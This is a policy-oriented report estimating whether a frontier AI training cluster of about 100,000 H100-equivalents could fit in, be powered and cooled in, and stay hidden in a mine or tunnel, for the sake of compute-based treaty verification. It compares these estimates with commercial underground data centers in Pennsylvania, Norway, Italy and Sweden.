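# Underground and hardened AI data centers, and whether they could run undetected

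## What hiding a data center underground would involve

An underground data center is a computing facility below ground, in a former mine, a tunnel, a cave or a bunker. Commercial ones are a small and expensive part of the industry. According to the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, most occupy spaces that already existed, and their builders planned for natural disasters or even nuclear strikes. Earlier, during the Cold War, governments on both sides moved command posts underground. Many underground military sites are also hardened, meaning strengthened to withstand weapons.

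Companies train the most capable AI systems on very large groups of specialized chips, which are hard to overlook when housed on open land, as in Texas. A government that wanted to run such a group in secret might therefore put it under a mountain. Whether outsiders would notice depends mostly on rock, electricity and heat, and partly on how intelligence services work.

### What an AI data center contains

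Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom* (2026) gives a short inventory of a data center: racks of servers, cables, cooling systems, a great deal of electricity and, in some cases, water. It calls the facility "remarkably uneventful" compared with an underground coal mine.

AI data centers run on accelerators, which are processors built for parallel arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A typical accelerator from the generation of Nvidia's H100 draws about 700 watts. From that figure, *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026) calculates that the eight accelerators in a server need 5.6 kilowatts and that a rack, the cabinet that holds eight such servers, needs about 45. Newer racks are denser. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one current Nvidia model holds 72 accelerators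 in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10.

During training, the AI chips constantly exchange results, so the network matters nearly as much as the chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) uses as a guide a design for 8,192 GPUs, in which a first layer of 256 switches connects to the servers and another 36 switches connect those 256 to one another. Copper cables between racks work up to about 3 meters, and the first layer's optical cables reach roughly 50 meters. The equipment therefore has to stand close together, which constrains the shape of any cavern that holds it.

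Electricity usually arrives from the grid through a substation, which lowers the voltage and switches circuits. Some sites burn natural gas in their own turbines, and most keep diesel generators for outages. Epoch AI reports that the plans for one data center in Anthropic's Project Rainier include 238 diesel generators.

Cooling takes up much of the remaining space. Liquid flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a water circuit, which carries the heat out of the hall. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes how the heat then moves through chillers, which are in effect large refrigerators, and cooling towers to the surroundings. Engineers call moving waste heat off the site "heat rejection", and an underground data center still needs it.

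Nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, because almost no energy leaves in any other form (the light in its outgoing fibers is negligible). Cooling and other support systems add to the load. Operators measure this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the power of the whole site divided by the power of its computing equipment. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) calculates that today's best liquid-cooled systems can reach a PUE of 1.07 to 1.08, while Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. For every 100 megawatts of computing, a site with the best systems therefore needs another 7 or 8 megawatts, and a site with a PUE of 1.4 needs another 40. Cooling accounts for 60 to 80 percent of that extra power, according to the breakdown in SemiAnalysis'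 *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2 Cooling Systems*. Better engineering can reduce the overhead, but the site must still remove the 100 megawatts of heat from the computing equipment.

For scale, this report uses a reference cluster of accelerators with the capacity of 100,000 H100s and a power draw of 150 megawatts. Capacity is measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100 chip, which Epoch AI sets at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents to train Grok 4, so the reference cluster matches the scale of a real frontier project, though no longer the largest. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 with the rest of the servers and the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*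 (2025) gives a figure of about 130 megawatts.

At 150 megawatts, the cluster uses as much electricity as about 140,000 American homes and gives off the same power as heat, day and night. These figures apply to one generation of hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also reports that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, chips two years newer would do the same work on less than 60 megawatts.

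### Kinds of underground site

The usual definitions come from *Hard and Deeply Buried Targets*, a chapter of a 2005 study by the US National Research Council. The military term "hard and deeply buried target" covers any structure deliberately built to withstand weapons, even one above ground. The Council classified hardened structures by the position of the roof over the working space. A shallow underground structure has its roof less than 20 meters down, while a deep one has at least 20 meters of soil or rock (the overburden) above it.

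Builders of shallow sites often use the "cut and cover" method, in which they dig a pit, build a concrete box in it and put the earth back. The pit is open to the sky during construction. Many such bunkers have cover equivalent to less than 3 meters of concrete. A more elaborate example in the Council's list, a national command post on the edge of a large city, lies under 11 meters of alternating soil, crushed rock and concrete slabs.

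To build a tunnel into a mountain, the crew digs an adit, a horizontal or gently sloping entrance, into the hillside, and the rock overhead gets thicker as they advance. One missile tunnel that the Council describes has two entrances, a single level and 120 meters of rock above the working area. A deep bunker lies further down and may also need shafts. The Council's example is a reserve command post for nuclear forces under 400 to 700 meters of sandstone, with several levels connected by elevators. Most underground command complexes and missile tunnels are shallower than 250 meters.

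The remaining option is to move into an old mine. Miners have already removed most of the rock, so there is less spoil (excavated rock and earth) to dispose of, and the site may already have a road and a power line. The drawback for anyone seeking secrecy is that the mine is usually on maps and known to former employees. Depth alone also doesn't make a mine hardened. Its entrances and ventilation shafts were built for miners, and an owner who fears bombs would have to rebuild them.

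### Protection and two kinds of secrecy

The Council wrote that adversaries use such facilities to "conceal and protect" what is inside them. Discussions of underground data centers tend not to distinguish the two. Protection means helping the site survive an attack, while concealment can mean hiding the site's existence or only its purpose.

A bunker can protect its contents without being secret. Cheyenne Mountain, the American command center in Colorado, is probably the most famous bunker in the world, and its granite still protects it. Once a site is covered, extra depth does little to hide it, because 3 meters of earth block a satellite's camera as completely as 300. Most of the extra rock is there to protect against bombs. Whatever still connects the site to the surface can give it away, including roads, entrances, power lines, and warm air or water. Analysts call any effect that can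 be observed from outside a signature. Some protective measures add to a site's signature, since air defenses and blast doors are conspicuous in a quiet valley.

Hiding a site's purpose is often the easiest of the three aims, because the owner can leave the site in full view. The Council's examples include a biological weapons bunker under 7 meters of soil inside a civilian bioproducts complex, with a large population within half a kilometer. Another is a command center in the basement of an army headquarters, in a city district with hospitals and schools. More than half of the known strategic sites lay in or near urban areas, so their owners had evidently not relied on remoteness.

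### Detection and identification

A site's existence stops being secret on detection, which means establishing that a site exists at a given place. Its purpose can stay secret until identification, which means establishing what the detected site is used for.

A large construction site in Beijing is visible in satellite images, but its purpose has to be inferred. The site covers about 1,500 acres, work apparently began in 2024, and US officials believe its holes are for bunkers, according to The Tribune's *Satellite images reveal China's wartime military complex in Beijing*. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, saw several possible underground facilities and possible passages between them, but said that a fuller assessment would need more information.

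Joe Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could hide a data center for artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Webster argues that a military command post would explain the guards, and that a nearby lake could supply cooling and partly mask the heat. Webster concedes that a non-specialist look at the evidence found no sign of large-scale computing, but adds that a covert program would conceal such signs anyway. No observation could disprove an argument of this form, so it is weak evidence about Beijing, though it does illustrate that excavation alone is consistent with many explanations.

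Data centers above ground are fairly easy to identify. Epoch AI, a research group that maps AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, looks for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. But Amazon's standard buildings, which can house tens of thousands of accelerators, show no obvious cooling fans from above. As of December 3, 2026, the group estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The database is a public project that concentrates on large sites, mostly in the United States, so it could miss this much capacity even if hardly any were hidden. The group can often locate a data center without knowing which company uses the chips.

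An underground data center may lack the easy visual clues, and other clues are ambiguous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that geophysical methods can detect digging but may not distinguish a future data center from any other excavation. Teague and colleagues found a similar problem under water, where the hum of a data center's transformers, at 100 or 120 hertz, resembles that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations.

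By 2005 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had identified about 10,000 hard and deeply buried targets in the territory of potential adversaries, about a fifth of which had a major strategic function. The number of known strategic sites was growing by about 10 percent a year, or some 200 sites. The Council attributed most of this growth to the discovery of existing sites rather than new construction, so many had stood for some time before American intelligence found them.

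### Why the question matters

Several groups have proposed international limits on AI development, and most of the proposals rely on controlling computing power. One reason, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), is that large clusters are physical and easier to monitor than data or algorithms. But inspectors can only visit places they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives verifiers two tasks. They must check that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and establish that there are no undeclared uses, which includes ruling out hidden data centers. An undeclared facility here means a data center that a state has not reported, although an agreement requires it to.

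The problem exists even without a treaty. Some strategists want rival states to deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening sabotage or attack, and Teague and colleagues note that this depends on being able to locate a rival's computing power.

### The claim, step by step

The claim that a large underground cluster could run undetected contains at least six separate premises, but those who worry about it and those who dismiss it often argue as if it were one.

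1. The cluster fits. The site has room for the racks and for the power and cooling equipment, in a layout that keeps the network cables short.
2. Nobody outside notices the digging, or those who notice accept an innocent explanation.
3. Electricity reaches the site unseen, from the grid or from generators on the spot.
4. The heat leaves unseen.
5. Whatever outsiders do see fails to reveal the purpose.
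6. All this lasts as long as the project needs, through construction, deliveries, repairs and changes of staff.

The sentence is true only if all six premises hold. If each had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all six hold would be about 26 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be about 53 percent. Independence is unrealistic, however, because a state with a disused tunnel complex next to a hydroelectric dam would already have gone some way toward meeting the first four, and careless security would probably cause a state to fail several.

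The fifth premise also differs from the three before it. If the aim is to hide the site's existence, one visible power line or plume of warm water can be enough to reveal it. If the aim is only to hide its purpose, outsiders may see the digging, power and heat as long as they attribute them to something else, such as a smelter or an army base. The premises about power and heat are then weaker and easier to satisfy, and success depends almost entirely on the cover story. Much of the disagreement about underground data centers arises because some people defend the claim that a site's purpose can be hidden, while others attack the stronger claim that its existence can be.

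Both versions concern one large cluster. A state could instead spread the chips over, say, 20 sites with 5,000 accelerators each and train a single model across them, though somewhat less efficiently. Each site would then need only about 6 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which makes space, power and heat far easier to hide. But the state would also need 20 construction projects and 20 staffs, any of which could reveal the program.

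## Whether a frontier training run would fit underground

Whether a secret cluster would fit in a mine or tunnel is largely a matter of arithmetic. Training a model takes a certain number of operations (single additions and multiplications). That number and the time available determine how many chips a project needs, and the number of chips determines how much power and floor space it needs.

### Operations

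The best evidence on current models comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that these models include some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far fewer operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the figure includes both the initial training on text and reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results.

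Patel and Nishball (2024) estimate in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, using some 20,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. Many of the Claude models of 2026 therefore needed less than five times as many operations as GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

"Most" allows for exceptions, which may well be the strongest models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶. Nesov's working guess was 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger successor, whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027. These guesses could be far off, since the disclosure had just led Nesov to halve an estimate for an earlier model. The disclosure also covers only released models, and by November Anthropic had an unreleased model that clearly outscored them.

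A treaty might prohibit training runs much smaller than those at the frontier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four would ban training outright above a fixed number of operations, which is 10²⁴ in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. A covert project might therefore break the strictest agreement with a model well behind the frontier, but comply with the loosest while training the best model in the world.

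### Days

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, half its 8-bit peak. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Patel and Nishball report that laboratories achieved about 40 percent of the peak on very large models. Each chip therefore does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The duration of a run is

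time = operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per second per chip).

A training run of 10²⁶ operations on the reference cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would take 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take ten times as long.

| Operations | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
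| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 years | 87 days | 9 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 12 years | 14 months | 43 days |

These times are approximate. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the cluster's peak speed, and Patel and Nishball put utilization at 35 percent of that peak, so the reference cluster would finish 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days. Hardware faults would lengthen the run, especially if technicians can't reach the machines quickly.

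A government willing to wait could use a much smaller site. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, it would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months, though competitors would have moved on to more advanced models by then. A run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations would be slow even on the reference cluster, and a government in a hurry would want several times as many chips.

### Megawatts

Published figures for the power draw of 100,000 H100-class chips range from about 130 to 200 megawatts, mainly because they include different things. Patel and Nishball attribute about 575 watts per chip to the server's processors, network cards and power supplies, on top of the H100's own 700. That makes 127.5 megawatts for 100,000 chips, which explains the estimate of about 130 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Storage, switches and other equipment outside the servers add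 roughly another 10 percent, and Patel and Nishball round the total up to 150 megawatts.

Teague and colleagues give 200 megawatts as a plausible high end for a cluster of newer chips such as Nvidia's B200. Each of these chips draws more power than an H100 but also performs more computation, so 100,000 of them amount to far more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

These figures may exclude cooling. Patel and Nishball also estimate that the cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 181 megawatts, which presumably includes cooling. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1 Electrical* explains that operators quote the maximum power their computing equipment can draw, and that AI training typically uses somewhat more than 80 percent of it.

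xAI's first Colossus data center, in Memphis, provides a rough check. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes it as holding roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and 30,000 newer chips, at about 300 megawatts. That is about 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips.

Newer hardware needs less power for the same capacity. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* covers a surface site in Chester, Virginia, that belongs to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing. It has 88,000 H100-equivalents, nearly the size of the reference cluster, and its computing equipment draws 82 megawatts. Epoch AI gives comparable figures for four of the largest AI data centers:

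| Site | Computing load | H100-equivalents | Megawatts per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 127 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 85 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 81 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 MW | 769,000 | 83 |
| Chester, Virginia (CoreWeave) | 82 MW | 88,000 | 93 |

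The sites with Nvidia chips need between 81 and 93 megawatts. New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own Trainium chips, needs about 50 percent more. A covert project might also need more power, because a state without access to Nvidia's latest chips might have to use less efficient ones.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a whole site typically needs 1.3 times the power of its computing equipment. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need between 105 and 121 megawatts with recent Nvidia chips, including cooling, about 165 with chips like those at New Carlisle, and about 195 with actual H100s. The reference figure of 150 megawatts is therefore a little low for a site full of H100s, and more than a well-supplied state would need for a site built now. Efficiency at the installed sites has also improved more slowly than the usual factor of 1.6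 a year.

### Floor space and volume

Chips take up little room. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing Joshua Clymer's work on classifying data centers, put a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 2,000 square meters. At that density, 100,000 would need 20,000 square meters, or about three soccer fields. An 8-meter ceiling would leave ample space above the racks for pipes, cables and air, and give the halls a volume of 160,000 cubic meters.

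The racks alone would need much less space. At 64 H100s to a rack, the cluster fills about 1,560 racks. If each takes up 3 square meters, including its share of the aisle, they occupy 4,700 square meters. Nvidia's 72-chip rack, the NVL72, is denser. According to *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024), it draws 130 kilowatts at full load and reaches 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic, under a favorable assumption that doubles the ordinary rate. Halving that number to remove the assumption, and again to convert to 8-bit arithmetic, makes one rack equivalent to 180 H100s. The reference cluster would need about 560 of these racks, which would draw 72 megawatts and occupy less than 2,000 square meters. Even with racks for storage and networking added, 20,000 square meters is ample.

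The rest of the facility takes more room than the chips. At surface data centers, chillers, cooling towers and backup generators usually stand outdoors and take up no floor space in the building. An underground site needs rooms for any of these that its owner doesn't want to leave outside, as well as for transformers, switchgear, batteries, pumps and heat exchangers. Assuming roughly another 20,000 square meters for this equipment and 10,000 for access tunnels, workshops, storage and staff, the total comes to 50,000 square meters and, at the same height, 400,000 cubic meters. A design that keeps its cooling equipment above ground could need considerably less.

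In a tunnel 20 meters wide and 8 meters high, the computing halls would take up 1 kilometer of length and the whole site 2.5 kilometers. Some former mines already used commercially are larger.

Large clusters on the surface are already split between buildings. Otherwise, the shape of an underground space could have been a bigger problem than its size, because the cheaper optical cables have a short reach. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that no single data center building could take a new 150-megawatt installation, so a cluster of 100,000 chips had to be spread across several buildings on one campus. Engineers group the chips into "islands" with a very fast network inside each and a slower one between them. Patel and Nishball describe a design with four islands of 24,576 H100s, and an older one at Meta in which connections between islands were seven times slower than those within.

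Training software can work around the slower links. Splitting the model itself among chips creates the most traffic, so engineers do this within an island. They use data parallelism between islands because it requires the least communication. In data parallelism, groups of chips hold copies of the model, train them on different data and combine the resulting updates.

The same arrangement would suit a row of rock chambers. A chamber 100 meters long and 20 wide has the 2,000 square meters that 10,000 H100-equivalents need, so ten chambers would hold the cluster. Optical equipment with a range of 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much as short-range equipment, and equipment for longer distances costs at least ten times as much. A compact group of chambers would stay well within 2 kilometers. The network would cost more than in a purpose-built hall, but the extra expense would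 be tolerable for a project of this size. The Chester site, which required no rock excavation, cost an estimated $3.1 billion.

### What the gigawatt campuses are for

The largest campuses would not fit in a site like this. Colossus 2 has eleven times the capacity of the reference cluster and would complete 10²⁶ operations in less than three days. Epoch AI tracks 96 AI data centers with a combined computing load of 15.1 gigawatts, or 19.6 gigawatts with cooling and other overhead, which is more than New York City's peak demand. If training most of Anthropic's models takes so few operations, a single training run can't be the reason for building on this scale.

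Companies use the rest for many purposes at once. Kaplan wrote, according to 机器之心, that computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, generating synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. Anthropic, for example, spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Its spending on computing and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

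A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, or 1.4 percent of that quarter's spending.

How reassuring this is depends on whether a covert project would need the other 98.6 percent. It would have no customers to serve, but if it had to develop the method itself, it would need to run many experiments, and having only a single underground cluster would be a severe handicap. A project that already knew the method from publications, espionage or its own earlier work in the open could skip most of those experiments.

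backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal, known as Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Nesov answered that much depends on how many operations the dangerous capabilities require. By Nesov's estimate, the efficiency gains of 2026 cut the cost of a given capability to about a third, so a model as capable as Fable 5 would still need around 10²⁶ operations. That is a fair correction to the idea that anyone can now train such a model. It does little to rule out a mountain, however, since 10²⁶ operations are a month's work for the reference cluster.

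The opposing argument is that frontier runs will outgrow any site a state could hide. In 2025 Epoch AI projected that, if trends held, the largest run in 2027 could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, these would draw about 2,000 megawatts before cooling. Over 100 days they would perform almost 9 × 10²⁷ operations, six times Nesov's guess for Anthropic's next large model. According to 机器之心, however, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever putting more than 10²⁶ operations into one run, provided that research keeps making training more efficient. So far the evidence from 2026 favors Kaplan's view, though it comes mostly from one company.

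### Projects that fit

A single training run of 10²⁶ operations using known methods would easily fit underground, and so would one of 3 × 10²⁶ if it could run for three months. A run of 10²⁷ operations in about the same time would require a very large but still conceivable underground project. A state would need 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.2 million cubic meters of space and, with recent Nvidia chips, 315 to 365 megawatts of power.

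A million H100-equivalents would need half a million square meters of floor space and more than a gigawatt of power. The largest old mines have enough space, so the obstacle at this scale is supplying electricity and removing heat. One hidden site could not replicate a leading company's whole operation, which includes running experiments and serving customers.

A run of 10²⁴ operations, the strictest proposed limit, takes 1,000 H100-equivalents 29 days. They would need about 200 square meters and 1.5 megawatts, so they could be housed in an ordinary commercial building instead of inside a mountain.

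## Commercial data centers in former mines and bunkers

Companies have run data centers underground for years, and their sites provide a check on the estimates above. Most of these data centers are in unused parts of mines, some of which are still active, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers are ugly why not bury them all*. Others are in old military shelters. The table compares three former or working mines.

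| | Boyers, Pennsylvania | Lefdal, Norway | Intacture, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous use | Limestone mine | Olivine mine | Dolomite mine, still working |
| Depth | 67 m | 60 m below sea level, 700 m into a mountain | 100 m |
| Floor area | 30,700 m² | 120,000 m² | About 4,000 m² in two main tunnels |
| Running | Up to 15.5 MW | About 40 MW | 6 MW |
| Planned | Not stated | 80 MW under contract, at least 200 MW later | Spare tunnel already dug |
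| Cooling | Underground lake, plus chillers on the surface | Fjord water | Outside air for most of the year |
| Power supply | Not stated | Grid, from local hydropower and wind | Mostly local hydropower |
| AI accelerators | Not stated | Yes | Yes, about 100 H100-equivalents |

### Boyers

Miners dug limestone at Boyers, north of Pittsburgh, from 1902 until the early 1950s, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). Iron Mountain, a records storage company, turned the mine into one of the world's largest underground archives and later added a data center. Iron Mountain's *W. Pennsylvania data center (WPA-1)* lists a power capacity of 15.5 megawatts, about a tenth of the reference cluster's draw. Actual use may be lower, since Data Center Frontier's *Iron Mountain Lands 2.4 MW Lease at Pa. Underground Data Center* describes a similar figure as the site's potential.

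Boyers has room for a much larger data center. Its underground complex covers 315 acres, about 25 times the 50,000 square meters estimated above for the reference cluster, although limestone pillars take up some of that area.

The cooling system pumps water from a lake inside the mine to heat exchangers, where it picks up heat from a separate water loop that runs through the data center. The warmed water flows back into the lake. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Iron Mountain Data Centers* credits this arrangement with an "unlimited run time" of cool water if a chiller plant fails. How long the water would stay cool depends on the load. The Department gives the lake's area as 35 acres. If its average depth were 3 meters, a load of 15.5 megawatts would warm it by one degree Celsius every day or two, not counting heat lost to the rock, the air and fresh groundwater. Iron Mountain's *Western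 Pennsylvania Data Center* gives the area as 100 acres, which at the same depth would slow the warming to one degree every four days.

In 2018 Iron Mountain added a chiller plant on the surface, partly as a backup and partly to use cold winter air, so even a data center of this size, with its own lake, now has cooling equipment in the open.

### Lefdal

Lefdal Mine Datacenter, on a fjord in western Norway, comes much closer to what a covert project would need. The mine once produced olivine, a mineral used in steelmaking, and reopened as a data center in 2017. *The Norwegian Solution*, a sales presentation by Andersson, the company's chief commercial officer, describes a mine 500 meters long, 350 meters wide and 160 meters from top to bottom, with a 2-kilometer spiral road. The first of its five levels holds power and network equipment. Level 3, the first that the company filled with computers,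 has a central avenue about 300 meters long and 14 side chambers, or "streets", each 13 meters wide, 16 meters high and up to 100 meters long.

The company builds its data halls inside the streets as separate three-story buildings. Each hall provides 10 to 15 megawatts, according to BeBeez's *Data mining* (2025), a reprint of an article from the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. Level 3 is designed for 80 megawatts. If every street had the maximum length, the 14 streets would enclose about 290,000 cubic meters, or 3,600 per megawatt. A 150-megawatt site at that density would need about 550,000 cubic meters, somewhat more than the 400,000 estimated above. This comparison is rough because many of the streets are shorter and the figure omits the avenue and the equipment on Level 1.

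Published figures for Lefdal's current size conflict. The December 2025 BeBeez article puts the capacity in use at 80 megawatts. But *Simplified Notification of a Concentration* (2026), which the British investment company 3i submitted to Norway's competition authority in July, lists 80 megawatts as reserved, with about 40 online and 40 under construction. The filing is probably right, since a false figure could bring a fine. It also fits a statement by 3i Infrastructure a few months earlier, which gave 37 megawatts in operation and 43 under construction.

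Lefdal's customers include developers who train large language models. Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* names Mercedes-Benz and the AI cloud provider Taiga Cloud among the tenants. The mine also houses Olivia, a Norwegian national supercomputer that has 304 Nvidia GH200 chips and draws only 219 kilowatts.

Available power limits how many accelerators the mine could run. Epoch AI finds that large sites with Nvidia chips need 81 to 93 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 40 megawatts would support 43,000 to 49,000 H100-equivalents, and the full 80 megawatts would support 86,000 to 99,000, nearly the whole reference cluster. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* (2026) projects a much lower ratio for a surface site in northern Norway, with 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 megawatts by the end of 2026, or 35 megawatts per 100,000. With chips that efficient, the part of Lefdal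 already running could power the reference cluster.

This is better evidence for the first premise, that the cluster fits, than any calculation from floor plans. The halls on Level 3 are also close enough together for a single training run, since two racks at opposite ends would be about half a kilometer apart.

### Power in, heat out

Lefdal draws electricity from the regional grid at 132 kilovolts. According to Andersson, four hydroelectric stations and some wind farms nearby can generate about 350 megawatts. The mine has two supplies, and the company could expand each to 200 megawatts. The directory entry *Northern Data AG* describes two parallel 22-kilovolt distribution lines inside the site. ABB, which supplied much of the electrical equipment, says each section has its own uninterruptible power supply, which takes over within milliseconds if the grid fails and carries the load until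 backup generators start.

Much of this equipment is there for reliability. The older presentation rates Level 3 at 40 megawatts with full backup for its systems, or 80 without it. A developer can restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy of the model, so a covert operator might well go without full backup to get twice the computing from the same space.

Two water circuits remove the heat. A closed freshwater loop runs through the data halls and cools either the air beside the racks or the chips directly. *The Norwegian Solution*, a newer presentation (Andersson, 2026), lists limits of 50 kilowatts per rack with air cooling and 300 with liquid. The freshwater then transfers its heat, in heat exchangers, to seawater that two pipelines bring from deep in the fjord. Level 3 has 12 of these exchangers, each with a capacity of 7.5 megawatts. Because the halls are below sea level, the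 company doesn't need powerful pumps to lift the water to them.

The seawater enters at about 9 °C all year and leaves at 20 °C, according to the older presentation. To remove 40 megawatts with that temperature rise, the pipes must carry about 0.9 cubic meters per second. The company can currently return the warm water to the fjord, but hopes to send it to a salmon farm. Lefdal guarantees a PUE of 1.15, so the site's overhead is small. This design needs a fjord, which most mines don't have.

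### Smaller and newer sites

The University of Trento and several local companies opened Intacture in June 2026, inside a working dolomite mine in the Italian Alps. The mine also holds stores of apples, cheese and sparkling wine, according to ServerNews' *Первый ЦОД, построенный в действующей шахте, открылся в Доломитовых Альпах* (2026). The builders dug new tunnels for the data center, so it gives a better idea than Lefdal of what a purpose-built site involves. Gpi's *A European First from Italy's National Recovery Plan* (2026), a press release from one of the owners, reports that the builders removed 63,000 cubic meters of rock for a 6-megawatt site. At that ratio, a 150-megawatt site would require removing nearly 1.6 million cubic meters, four times the estimate above.

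A larger project would probably do better, because Intacture's total includes fixed items such as a 40-meter shaft to the surface offices. It may also include the spare tunnel mentioned in 9Colonne's *Italy's first underground mine data center opens in Trentino*. The work went quickly. The partners founded the company in September 2023, finished digging in 2024, and had a tested supercomputer in place by December 2025. Gpi says the AI cluster can reach about 200 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second). If that figure is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 100 H100s, or a thousandth of the reference cluster.

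Bahnhof, a Swedish internet provider, runs the Pionen data center in a 1943 civil defense bunker about 30 meters below Stockholm. Its backup power comes from diesel engines built for German submarines, and its past customers include WikiLeaks. The company is now converting a second wartime bunker, under Gothenburg.

The Norwegian company Green Mountain has a data center in a former NATO ammunition store near Stavanger. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) says that what appears to be this site has six halls inside the mountain and draws cooling water from 100 meters down in the fjord. Lefdal has a similar setup.

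Data centers and warehouses share the limestone mines around Kansas City and Springfield, Missouri. The miners left thick pillars to support the roof, with broad, level floors between them, and trucks can drive straight in from the road.

### What remains visible

From outside, Lefdal looks like a doorway in a rock face. Andersson told Data Center Dynamics that a data center of this kind would normally be a big gray building, "but we're hidden", and that no local resident had ever complained. The lack of complaints shows that the site is unobtrusive, but not that it would be hard to find, and the neighbors know what is in the mountain.

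An observer could still see the entrance and its road, the high-voltage lines, the trucks that bring equipment, and the pipelines where they enter the fjord. A thermal sensor might detect the warm water. At Boyers, the chiller plant and the entrance road are visible. Nearly a fifth of Intacture's floor area is above ground, including offices.

All these companies also leave records. A single filing by 3i gives Lefdal's address, power capacity, approximate number of employees (47) and the home countries of its customers. None of the operators built a secret data center, because they need customers to find them. Bahnhof even gave Pionen waterfalls and a glass conference room above the servers.

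The commercial sites provide little evidence about whether a hidden data center would be found, because nobody had to search for them and a successful secret site wouldn't appear in the trade press. Miller notes that there is little public information about underground military computing centers, and that governments intend it that way.

### Engineering limits

Water is a constant problem in mines. The rock at Boyers and Intacture stays at about 12 °C, and moisture in summer air at 25 °C and 60 percent humidity condenses on any surface colder than about 17 °C. Blowing untreated outside air into the tunnels would soon wet the walls, so operators need dehumidifiers and tight control of ventilation. TechTarget's *Benefits and challenges of underground data centers* also warns of leaks at sites near water. Lefdal puts its racks in separate buildings inside the mine, and their roofs keep off any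 drips.

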